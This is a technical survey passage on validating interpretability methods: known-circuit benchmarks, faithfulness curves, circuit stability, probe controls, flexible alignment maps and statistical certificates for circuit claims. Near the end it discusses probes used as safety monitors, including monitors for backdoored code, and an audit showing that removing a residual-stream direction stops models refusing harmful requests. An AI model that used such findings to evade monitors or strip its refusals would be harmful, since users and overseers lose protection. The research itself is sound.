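Checking a metric against the mechanism requires a model whose mechanism is known. Tracr provides such models, but most of their weights are zero, which makes them very unlike trained networks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers, each to contain a specified circuit. Most of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and one is a simplified IOI circuit.

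The training matches each step of the program to a head or MLP. It then patches in that component's activation from another input and penalises the network if its output doesn't change as the program predicts. With only this penalty, the network can still do part of the computation in components outside the circuit, so Gupta and colleagues also patch those components and penalise any change in the output. In the 16 main models, both kinds of patching gave the intended result on 100% of validation examples.

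When the true circuit is known, researchers can score a search method by whether it finds the right connections. They rank the connections by estimated importance and compute the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. By this measure, ACDC clearly did better than a version of subnetwork probing, an approach that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons based on published circuits had not shown a clear difference between the two methods.

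Geng and colleagues used ten of these models as well as the four tasks above. In one model, task 93, $F$ with zero ablation misranked 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one, with an average gap of 61 percentage points. The known circuit agrees with the intact model 99.9% of the time, so the edited circuits that $F$ ranked higher were both structurally wrong and far worse at reproducing the model's answers. This is stronger evidence than any of the results for pretrained models.

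But zero ablation is a harsh test for these models. Gupta and colleagues trained them by patching from other inputs, so a component outside the circuit can still supply a constant, like $b$ in the opening example. When they ablated with zeros, some components outside the circuits did affect the output. Across all ten models, $F$ misranked 30% of comparisons with the known circuit under zero ablation but only 3% under resampling, which is much closer to how the circuits were defined.

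The known circuits also show that an incorrect circuit can have a high $Q$. On task 2, the known circuit agrees with the intact model on 97.8% of answers, but the 30 circuits found by EAP-IG average 100%, so $Q$ ranks other circuits above the correct one. On task 111, agreement was still 90% after Geng and colleagues replaced 75% of the known circuit's connections, so agreement can be high even when most of the connections are wrong. On the eight other tasks where they could make this edit, agreement fell to between 3% and 11%.

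Even a known circuit must be converted into the form a metric tests. The circuit for task 113 nominally has 30 connections. Geng and colleagues had to include every outgoing connection from its components, for a total of 587, to make it run as intended when they ablated individual connections.

InterpBench models are very small, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues suggest using them as a minimum standard, because a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model. Even if a method succeeds on them, it may still fail on a large model.

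### Scoring a method at many circuit sizes

Most search methods rank connections by importance and then need a cut-off, which determines the circuit's size. A method may look good at one cut-off and bad at another. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem in MIB by computing normalised faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and plotting it as a curve. They summarise the curve in two ways:

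- The **integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The **integrated circuit–model distance (CMD)** is the area between the curve and the line at 1, where a circuit's score equals the full model's. Zero is best.

Suppose we measure two methods at four sizes:

| Share of connections kept | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
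| Method X, faithfulness | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Method Y, faithfulness | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Between two sizes, the area is the width times the average height. For X, the CPR is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.98. For CMD, the heights are the distances from 1, which are 1, 0, 0.2 and 0, so the CMD is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.18.

X has a better CPR than Y but a worse CMD, because X's circuit scores above 1 at half the network's size. CPR is therefore suited to finding the parts that support a behaviour, and CMD to explaining everything the model does.

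Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. With Mueller and colleagues' ten sizes, 80% of the range lies between circuits that keep a fifth of the connections and the full model. The small circuits that researchers present as explanations have little effect on either area, so the whole curve is more informative than the areas.

CPR and CMD don't solve context distortion either, since every point on the curve is an ordinary faithfulness score based on logit difference. Mueller and colleagues fix the replacement prompts in advance, which makes methods comparable but doesn't show whether other prompts would rank them in the same order. So it helps that MIB also includes a model with a known IOI circuit, on which they report AUROC.

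### Does the search return the same circuit again?

A score can also be misleading because the circuit being scored depends partly on which examples happened to be sampled. In the resampling study described earlier, Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuits from repeated searches overlap using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have an index of 72 / 128, or 0.56.

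That average came from resampling the original dataset with replacement. Generating a new dataset gave an average of 0.79, and paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.80. The paraphrasing average leaves out one of the three tasks, subject–verb agreement, so the figures aren't fully comparable.

One cause is that a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 small by patching every connection on every prompt, and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's faster estimates, it was often larger than the mean. A search averages these noisy numbers and applies a cut-off, so a small change in the data can move many connections across it.

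The search settings matter at least as much. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, seven configurations of EAP and its variants produced Greater-Than circuits of 10 to 33 connections. Six of these circuits differed from the model on 19% or 20% of prompts. Yet two of those six, with 10 and 28 connections, shared only three connections, giving an index of 0.086.

The index was similarly low for the same model's IOI circuits, reaching 0.071, but those results are less informative because there is no reason to expect failed circuits to resemble each other. The IOI circuits had 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts.

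Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. This is a rule of thumb, not a statistical guarantee. They also note that instability doesn't prove that several explanations fit equally well, because some of it may come from small samples or poor estimates.

### How overlap depends on ties and baselines

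The overlap between two circuits depends on what a researcher counts. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

Sheng and Fu ranked attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections pass through each, and compared the top ten in each model. On proofs that both models got right, the two sets had a Jaccard index of 0.67, but most of this overlap came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had equal counts, and the software took them in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.03.

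If all 1,024 heads in each model had the same count, taking them in order would select the first ten in both models, and the overlap would be perfect even though the ranking contained no information.

Groups of similar connections had an index of 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups chosen at random in proportion to their scores. This is almost no evidence of a shared circuit. At the other sparsity levels tested, the overlap on correctly solved proofs was above the random average.

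A high index can be uninformative for the same reason. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the index for groups of connections was 0.78 to 0.80. In the model with 75% of its weights at zero, a random selection of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77. Méloux and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 applies to individual connections, but any such threshold needs a random baseline.

Some conclusions did hold up. Sheng and Fu compared models given three kinds of training before reinforcement learning. For each type of circuit they extracted, the ranking of the three conditions by circuit size stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. Claims about a circuit's size may therefore be reliable even when claims about its components are not. These results come from one artificial task, so how often this happens in ordinary language models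 is unknown.

### Which settings to vary and report

The claim being tested determines some settings. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating connections if the claim is that particular connections matter, and ablating at particular token positions if the claim names those positions. The replacement prompts should differ from the originals only in the information the circuit is supposed to process.

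Where the claim leaves a choice open, it is worth trying more than one option:

- **Replacement values.** Resampling and average activations are reasonable defaults. Zeros are useful mainly if the circuit is meant to include constant background signals.
- **Metric.** KL divergence, logit difference and answer agreement can fail under different ablations, so researchers should report all three, with the order of averaging and the spread across prompts.
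- **Data and search settings.** Repeating the search on resampled prompts, and with another estimator or cut-off, shows which connections keep appearing.
- **Comparison.** An overlap figure should come with the unit it counts, the rule for breaking ties and the overlap expected by chance.

A comparison between two circuits should also match their sizes and report the difference in their faithfulness scores, not just which score is higher. If another reasonable ablation method changes their order, or the difference amounts to two runs in 300, the result should be reported as a tie.

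A circuit search can exploit whatever ablation it uses. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that when a search can ablate many components completely, it can remove components that matter but whose effects cancel. Almost any result is then possible with very few components left. The commenter suggests ablating components stochastically instead. A simpler precaution is to score the final circuit with an ablation that the search did not use.

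## Does reading the activations directly solve the problem?

Recording a network's activations means researchers don't have to infer them from outputs. But a recording is only a long list of numbers, so researchers usually train a probe to find out what information it contains. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form this type of probe can extract.

The network may not use the information a probe finds. In the earlier network with hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$, a probe can predict $x$ perfectly from either the first value or the third, but only the third affects the output.

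The probe may also compute the answer itself. Suppose a layer stores two input bits, $a$ and $b$, and we want to know whether the network has computed their XOR. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. A probe with its own hidden layer can get all four right by computing XOR from $a$ and $b$, so its perfect score shows only that the layer stores the two bits.

### Control tasks

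In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same probes on these labels. ELMo's training had nothing to do with the random labels, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

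| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech.

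Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is which.

That explanation points to a weakness of the method, because a vector that identifies a word also determines the word's random label. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels remove the influence of the activations. Its own probing method reached 74% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic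 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which penalises a probe for needing a lot of data or a complicated rule.

Researchers still use control tasks, but a good one has to preserve the shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on those. The real probes' AUROC, the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 in the tests on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263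 in those on Qwen 2.5 7B, a difference that position can't explain.

Even a very clear result on a control task doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes that track whether a running count is odd or even were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes stayed at 50%. Deleting the direction the probe found and checking whether the output changes is not a test of necessity, as the paper's subtitle states. If a network stores $x$ in two directions, it can still use one after the other is deleted. Training a new probe after the deletion would reveal the second copy.

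### Random networks as a baseline

Another check is to run the same analysis on a network that can't have learned the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

For a neural network, the equivalent of the salmon is a copy with random weights. If $B$ random copies are probed in the same way as the trained network, and $k$ of them do at least as well, the p-value is

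$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

One test used BERT, an older language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network still passes on some information about which words it received, and a word like "dreadful" is enough to identify a negative review without further processing. In the same test on parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the random copies.

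These results show that a probe can find the information whether or not training taught the network to compute it, but they don't show that the other layers lack it.

The choice of baseline matters too. In a test on Pythia-160m, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained model's starting vectors for each token, and only the later layers were random. Probes on the starting vectors alone reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, but that could mean only that the trained layers preserve information that random layers damage. To show that the trained layers add spatial information, their $R^2$ also has to exceed 0.45.

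### When the alignment map does the computation

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) goes further than a probe, because it tests what happens when the activations change. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable $v$.
2. An *alignment map*, which must be reversible, translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold $v$.
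3. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the coordinates for $v$ from one run into the other, translates the result back into activations and runs the remaining layers.
4. The test succeeds if the output is what the algorithm would give after the same change to $v$.

This procedure does not directly check that the chosen coordinates hold $v$. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, researchers train the alignment map to make the network produce the expected outputs. IIA is therefore still an output-based metric, with a trained component inserted into the network.

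Researchers usually restrict the map to a rotation or something similar. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped that restriction and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network and any algorithm that solve the same task have an alignment map that gives a perfect IIA.

To see why, suppose a network computes $a$ AND $b$. Someone proposes a roundabout algorithm that first computes $v = a$ XOR $b$, then outputs 1 if $a$ is 1 and $v$ is 0. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose also that the alignment map gives every activation vector two coordinates, the value of $v$ and a label identifying the input.

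| | $v$ | Label | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on (1, 0) | 1 | "10" | 0 |
| Run on (1, 1) | 0 | "11" | 1 |
| First run with $v$ from the second | 0 | "10" | should be 1 |

No input produces the combination in the last row, because $v$ is always 1 when the input is (1, 0). The map can therefore translate that combination back into any unused activation vector, including one that makes the network output 1. Doing the same for every other such combination gives an IIA of 100%, even if the network never computes XOR.

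The trick works only if the activations identify the input and each output has an activation vector that can produce it. These are two of the theorem's assumptions. The others are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task.

#### Untrained language models

The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps work on them too. They tested Pythia models on IOI, using an algorithm whose one variable records the order in which the two names appear. With a nonlinear map, they reached 100% IIA in randomly initialised models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models can't do IOI even after training.

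They also tested the largest model at checkpoints throughout training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one before training started. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

A flexible map can also remove evidence about where a network stores information. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, the variable for whether a pair matched was much harder to change with linear maps in the third layer than in earlier ones. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

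The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and training may not find it. For one of the algorithms tested on that small network, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. More importantly, IIA was low when the IOI test used names that had not appeared in training. A map that has only memorised how to steer the network on its training examples should fail in this way, so testing on new names is a good check. Comparing the result with a random network's is another, provided that a new map is trained for the random network.

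Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the worst of the problem, but the test may then miss a real mechanism if the network stores the variable nonlinearly. Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found a linear map with a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. A single direction can also get a perfect IIA by opening a dormant pathway, as in the $h = (x, 0, x)$ network.

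### What probes read beyond output confidence

A probe may pass all these checks and still reveal nothing that we couldn't learn from the outputs. Carmichael (2026) tested this in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* for probes that predict a model's loss on each token. A model's confidence, the probability of its top token, is already a fairly good guide to the loss, so a probe could do well just by reading confidence from the activations.

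Carmichael measured the correlation between the probe's predictions and the loss, then removed the part that other quantities explain. The table shows the results for GPT-2 small.

| What Carmichael controlled for | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.514 |
| Confidence | 0.289 |
| Confidence and size of the activation vector | 0.289 |
| Both, plus how spread out the output distribution is | 0.211 |
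| Confidence, size and a predictor trained on the final layer | 0.140 |

Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and vector size removed an average of 60.3% of the original correlation. The drop ranged from about 44% in GPT-2 small to 75.8%. A raw probe score can therefore greatly overstate what reading the activations adds.

The remaining correlation of 0.140 is evidence that a middle layer makes some information easier to read than the final layer does. It doesn't show that the outputs lack this information, because a better predictor might recover it. But wider predictors left the remaining correlation roughly unchanged when Carmichael tried them on another model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

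Carmichael uses "observability" to mean the correlation that remains after controlling for confidence and vector size. It describes what a linear probe can read from recorded *activations*, whereas the control-theory term describes what an observer can work out from *outputs*. Carmichael's observability doesn't measure whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

Observability in this sense varied a lot between models. Among the Pythia models, it was about 0.10 in the three with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the other six. In one of the three, which has 1.4 billion parameters, it fell from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 by the end, even though the model got steadily better at predicting text.

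So a probe that works on one model may find almost nothing in another that is just as capable. The title's claim that architecture determines this needs more evidence. The three low-scoring models were trained separately, but they share the same combination of layers and heads, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters. Carmichael repeated each measurement with seven random seeds for the probe, not for the model. Training more models with the same architecture from different seeds would be a much stronger test.

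### Incomplete recordings

The discussion so far has assumed that the researcher can record any activation. A study by He and colleagues examined what happens when some activations are missing. It used integrated information, which is the amount of causal structure a system loses when it is split into parts at its weakest point. The network studied had four on/off units. Each unit is supposed to switch on if an odd number of its inputs are on, but it is sometimes in the wrong state.

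Suppose an experimenter sets the starting state of a four-unit network and records three of the units one step later. The fourth unit's reliability has no effect on these recordings, because within that step it influences only the fourth unit's own next state. But it affects the network's integrated information. In one case, the same recordings were compatible with values as low as 0 and as high as 1.13 bits, where the maximum for any four-unit system is 1.21 bits. More trials don't help, because they only repeat measurements of the other three units.

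Longer recordings can reveal more about hidden units but may still leave ambiguity. He and colleagues proved that, in a five-unit network with two hidden units, recordings of any length depend only on the product of the two hidden units' *fidelities*. A unit that is right with probability $p$ has a fidelity of $2p - 1$, so guessing gives 0 and perfect reliability gives 1.

A simpler case shows why only the product matters. Suppose a signal passes through two hidden units in a row, and each copies it with some probability of error.

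| | Unit 1 correct | Unit 2 correct | Product of fidelities | Signal arrives correctly | Correct after setting unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90% | 70% | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 66% | 70% |
| Network B | 82% | 75% | 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 | 66% | 75% |

Recording the signal as it arrives can't distinguish the two networks. But if the experimenter sets unit 1 to a known value, that unit's errors no longer matter and the recording depends only on unit 2. In the five-unit network, a single intervention on a hidden unit also removed the ambiguity, even though the experimenter still couldn't record that unit.

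This problem needn't arise for a researcher who has a model's weights and can record everything. It could arise for an outside auditor if a company lets them see only some of the model's activations. Permission to intervene on a few hidden components may then help the auditor more than any number of extra recordings.

### Accurate estimates and good decisions

Researchers often read a model's internal state to choose things such as which components to remove or which requests to block. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tested whether more accurate estimates lead to better choices.

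In one test on the IOI heads in GPT-2 small, the task was to choose a set of heads whose removal would lower the logit difference by a target amount, such as 1, on every prompt. Erramilli trained several estimators on 160 earlier ablations to predict each set's average effect. An estimator that allowed for interactions between groups of heads, such as the Name Movers and their backups, reduced the average prediction error from 0.486 to 0.395. But the sets it chose missed the target by an average of 1.015, barely better than the 1.016 for the simpler estimator.

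An average hides variation between prompts. If the target is a drop of 1 in the logit difference, removing one set might produce that drop on every prompt, while removing another produces a drop of 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest. Both average 1, but the second misses the target by 1 on every prompt.

Erramilli then trained an estimator to predict the size of the miss directly. On new prompts with a target of 1, choices based on its predictions missed by 0.891 on average. Choices based on the average effect missed by 1.093, worse than leaving the model alone, which misses by exactly 1. Erramilli picked this target because the new estimator had done better there in a pilot. With a target of 0.5, leaving the model alone was better than using either estimator.

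More accurate estimates do sometimes lead to better decisions. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) compares ten estimators used to steer a small transformer's internal state towards a target, and the more accurate ones generally steered it better (rank correlation 0.95). The study also deliberately mixed an unrelated internal state into the estimate and the edit. It concludes that getting closer to the target doesn't show that an edit used the intended internal direction.

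#### A perfect probe that makes poor choices

Erramilli also tested probes as safety monitors. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received requests to read, delete or otherwise handle files, and half the requests lacked the necessary permission. A monitor could block 10% of requests and send another 10% for review. A probe on the model's activations separated authorised from unauthorised requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Yet its average loss, which counts the harm it let through and unnecessary interventions, was 3.334. A monitor that used only the requested action, without checking permission, had a slightly lower loss of 3.176.

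The perfect probe failed because there were far more unauthorised requests than the monitor could stop, and the probe didn't rank the dangerous ones first. Multiplying its score by the severity of the requested action lowered the loss to 2.155. It also lowered the AUROC to 0.954, because some harmless requests to delete files now ranked above unauthorised requests to read them.

The activations were unnecessary here. Erramilli multiplied severity by the difference between the model's output scores for blocking and allowing the request. This gave a loss of 1.744, almost equal to the 1.740 achieved by knowing the correct answers. Erramilli added this comparison after seeing the original results, but the gap is large.

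In another task, reading the activations helped a lot. The monitor had to find programs with hidden backdoors when only 1% of programs had one and it could check only 2% of the programs. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations missed 2.65 backdoors on average, while a monitor trained on the model's output scores missed 9.15 and one trained on the text of the programs missed 9.05. The best activations to read came from a prompt with an instruction to judge the code for Gemma-2-9B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B, but from a prompt without that instruction for Qwen2.5-7B.

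## How many experiments does a claim about a circuit need?

Suppose a researcher patches three attention heads on 100 prompts, and the output changes as predicted on 93 of them. This is weak evidence that the prediction holds for more than 90% of all such prompts. If the true rate were exactly 90%, about 21% of samples of this size would still show 93 or more successes.

Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers rarely report uncertainty for the circuits they find. More prompts would reduce that uncertainty. He and colleagues proved a lower limit on the average number of trials a reliable test needs.

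### The nearest false alternative

He and colleagues define a certificate as a rule for when to stop experimenting and accept a claim. Its error level $\alpha$ is the highest probability of accepting a false claim, no matter how the network works or how often the researcher checks the results along the way.

The number of trials depends on $D^*$, the information per trial that separates the real mechanism from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false:

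$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w\; \inf_{\theta'}\; \sum_a w_a\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the real mechanism, and $\theta'$ ranges over all the mechanisms that would make the claim false. The researcher spends a share $w_a$ of the trials on experiment $a$, and $P^a$ gives the probabilities of that experiment's results. The infimum corresponds to the alternative mechanism that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum corresponds to the best mix of experiments for ruling it out.

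If $D^*$ is zero, more trials can't help, because no available experiment separates the real mechanism from every false alternative. Networks P and Q from earlier have identical outputs, but hidden unit 1 holds the sum only in Q. Any certificate based on outputs alone therefore has probability at most $\alpha$ of accepting the claim that unit 1 holds the sum, even for Q. An unrecorded unit can cause the same problem.

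If $D^*$ is above zero, a certificate that is sure to accept the claim eventually needs an average of at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials. He and colleagues also constructed certificates that approach this minimum as $\alpha$ shrinks, even though the researcher doesn't know the mechanism in advance.

### A worked example with a 90% threshold

Suppose the claim is that patching a set of heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompts. In each trial, we patch in the heads' activations from another prompt at the last token, as in the Pythia experiments. The trial succeeds if the model switches to that prompt's answer.

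If the true success rate is 95%, the nearest false alternative is a rate of exactly 90%, since lower rates are easier to rule out. A success is slightly more likely at 95% than at 90%, so it adds $\ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054$ to the evidence for the claim. A failure is half as likely, so it adds $\ln(0.05/0.10) = -0.693$. The average per trial is

$$D^* = 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} = 0.0514 - 0.0347 = 0.0167$$

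With $\alpha = 0.05$, the evidence has to reach $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, which takes at least $3.0/0.0167 \approx 180$ trials on average. If the true rate is 91%, each trial is much less informative:

$$D^* = 0.91\ln\frac{0.91}{0.90} + 0.09\ln\frac{0.09}{0.10} = 0.010055 - 0.009482 = 0.000573$$

The minimum is now about 5,200 trials.

| True success rate | $D^*$ | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
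| 99% | 0.0713 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.0167 | 180 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | 1,300 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |

For a small gap $\Delta$ above a threshold $\tau$, $D^*$ is approximately $\Delta^2 / (2\tau(1-\tau))$, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of experiments needed.

The minimum is an average, so a researcher may finish sooner by luck. But limiting the number of trials also limits how often a certificate can accept the claim. If it accepts within $B$ trials with probability $\pi$, then the KL divergence between success probabilities of $\pi$ and $\alpha$ can't exceed $B D^*$. With a true rate of 91% and at most 1,000 trials, no valid certificate can accept the claim more than about 41% of the time.

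The number of trials needed to certify a claim about a circuit depends on the gap between the circuit's success rate and the threshold, not on the circuit's size. In GPT-2 small, the best set of three heads succeeds on 90.5% of prompts and the best set of four on 98.2%. Certifying that at most four heads suffice takes at least 55 trials on average, while certifying that at most three suffice takes roughly 20,000. In He and colleagues' simulated audits, the claim about three heads took a median of 93,916 trials. In a model with the same architecture but a different seed, the best pair succeeds on 97.5% of prompts, and certifying that two heads suffice took a median of 391 trials.

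Most of those 93,916 trials add very little useful information. Few explanations depend on whether a success rate is 89.9% or 90.5%, and with a threshold of 80%, the minimum for the same three heads would be about 73 trials. But it matters that the researcher chooses the threshold before seeing the results, because a convenient one is easy to find afterwards.

### One sufficient set, or every smaller set

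"Some set of at most three heads suffices" is an existential claim, so one set that works, called a witness, is enough to establish it. The minimum number of experiments is the number needed to test the witness that requires the fewest.

"No smaller set suffices" is a universal claim, so to establish it, the researcher has to rule out every individual head and every pair. Suppose there are 101 smaller sets, 100 with a success rate of 50% and one with a rate of 85%. Ruling out each of the 100 takes about 6 trials, and ruling out the last one takes about 245, for a total of about 830.

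Ruling out a set that never succeeds takes two experiments, because a set with a 90% success rate would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time. But a large model may have more than 100,000 pairs of heads to test.

Researchers who test many sets usually need stricter standards for each one, because every extra candidate is another chance for a lucky result to mislead them. This applies to existential claims too. To account for it, He and colleagues give less weight to candidates that the search proposes later, and count only trials they ran after the search had proposed the set. The number of experiments needed then depends on how early the search proposes a good set, not on how many sets exist.

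A universal claim needs no such correction. If the claim is false, at least one smaller set reaches the threshold. The researcher can accept the claim only by wrongly ruling out that set, which happens at most 5% of the time.

### False claims from small samples

Researchers more often score their candidates on a batch of prompts and take the scores at face value. He and colleagues tested this practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point, in six models with the GPT-2 small architecture. It accepted the false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. In 3,600 simulated audits of false claims about these models, the certificates accepted none.

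Sampling error alone can explain a figure of this size. A single set with a true rate of 89.5% scores above 90% in about 39% of samples of 100 prompts. Choosing the best of many sets makes such errors more likely. In a small recurrent network with 42 candidate sets, the best of which was also half a point below the threshold, the error rate was 59%.

A claim that is false by half a point is nearly true, so these mistakes are less serious than they sound. Larger mistakes are easier to avoid with more data. When the best set in the recurrent network was two points short, the error rate was 39% with 100 trials per set and 2% with 1,000.

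### Audits of seven language models

He and colleagues then tried certificates on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. Before the first live trial, they recorded each claim that at most $k$ heads suffice and the number of trials they predicted it would need.

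They audited 223 claims and certified 220 of them, using between 32 and 45,329 trials for each. All 220 sets also passed their thresholds on a fresh sample of prompts. The three uncertified claims were all about the smallest model and had a 98% threshold. The sets they tested most for these claims had observed success rates of 98.04% to 98.10%, and 200,000 trials were not enough to determine whether the true rates met the threshold.

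He and colleagues recorded only claims that the pilot already supported, so the high success rate doesn't mean that nearly all claims about circuits are true. It does show that certification takes a practical number of interventions. The median number was three times the theoretical minimum, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range, which was meant to contain 80% of them. Finding the circuits took far more interventions, with 8 million for the searches and pilots compared with about 335,000 for the certificates.

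The results for capitals show how many more experiments the universal claims need. All three models below are from the Qwen2.5 family and answer almost perfectly. The threshold is 90%.

| Parameters | Certified circuit size | Trials to show this many heads suffice | Trials to rule out single heads | Trials to rule out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3 | 100 | 800 | 114,148 |
| 1.5 billion | 2 | 132 | 800 | not needed |
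| 3 billion | 3 | 100 | 1,152 | 331,456 |

Each certificate has a 5% error level. The claim that a circuit's size is exactly three depends on three certificates, so the chance that it is wrong could be as high as 15%.

### What the certificates establish

The certified quantity is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), a metric based on the model's outputs. The certificate shows that replacing these heads' outputs at the last token is enough to switch the model's answer on most prompts of the kind tested. It doesn't show what the heads compute.

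Finding a sufficient set of heads by patching doesn't identify the whole circuit. In GPT-2 small, the three sufficient heads are all S-Inhibition Heads. The set omits the Name Mover Heads, which copy the name to the output, because they still run normally and respond to the patched heads. The result therefore shows that three heads can control the answer when the rest of the network is intact, not that they can reproduce the behaviour with everything else ablated.

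A certificate also has the same weaknesses as the test it is based on. Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment maps reached 100% IIA on some prompts in untrained models, and about 29 successes in a row on those prompts would certify an IIA above 90%.

In a similar case, He and colleagues audited the claim that removing some direction from the residual stream makes a model answer more than 90% of harmful requests without refusing. They certified it with 120 to 200 trials in the five models that normally refuse most such requests. Refusal rates in those models fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%, a convincing effect. But they also certified the claim with 120 trials for a model that normally refuses only 6% of harmful requests. That model meets the 90% threshold without any intervention, so the certificate is correct but, as they acknowledge, is little evidence of what the direction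 does.

The test also counts a response as a refusal only if one of 23 phrases appears in its first 12 tokens, so a model that produced gibberish after the intervention would count as no longer refusing.

### Certifying an average score

A researcher may care more about the size of an effect than about whether it exceeds a threshold. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a way to put reliable error bars on the average of any score between 0 and 1. The researcher has to state which inputs and interventions the average covers.

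An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance. A researcher who keeps checking, and stops when the result looks good, has many chances to be misled. Asiaee therefore uses a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every trial. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true average, so the researcher can stop at any point.

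One of the scores, recovery, is the normalised faithfulness of a patched run, where the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. Asiaee counts negative values as 0 and values above 1 as 1. This prevents an overshoot on one prompt from offsetting a shortfall on another, but a patch that overshoots on every prompt still gets a perfect score.

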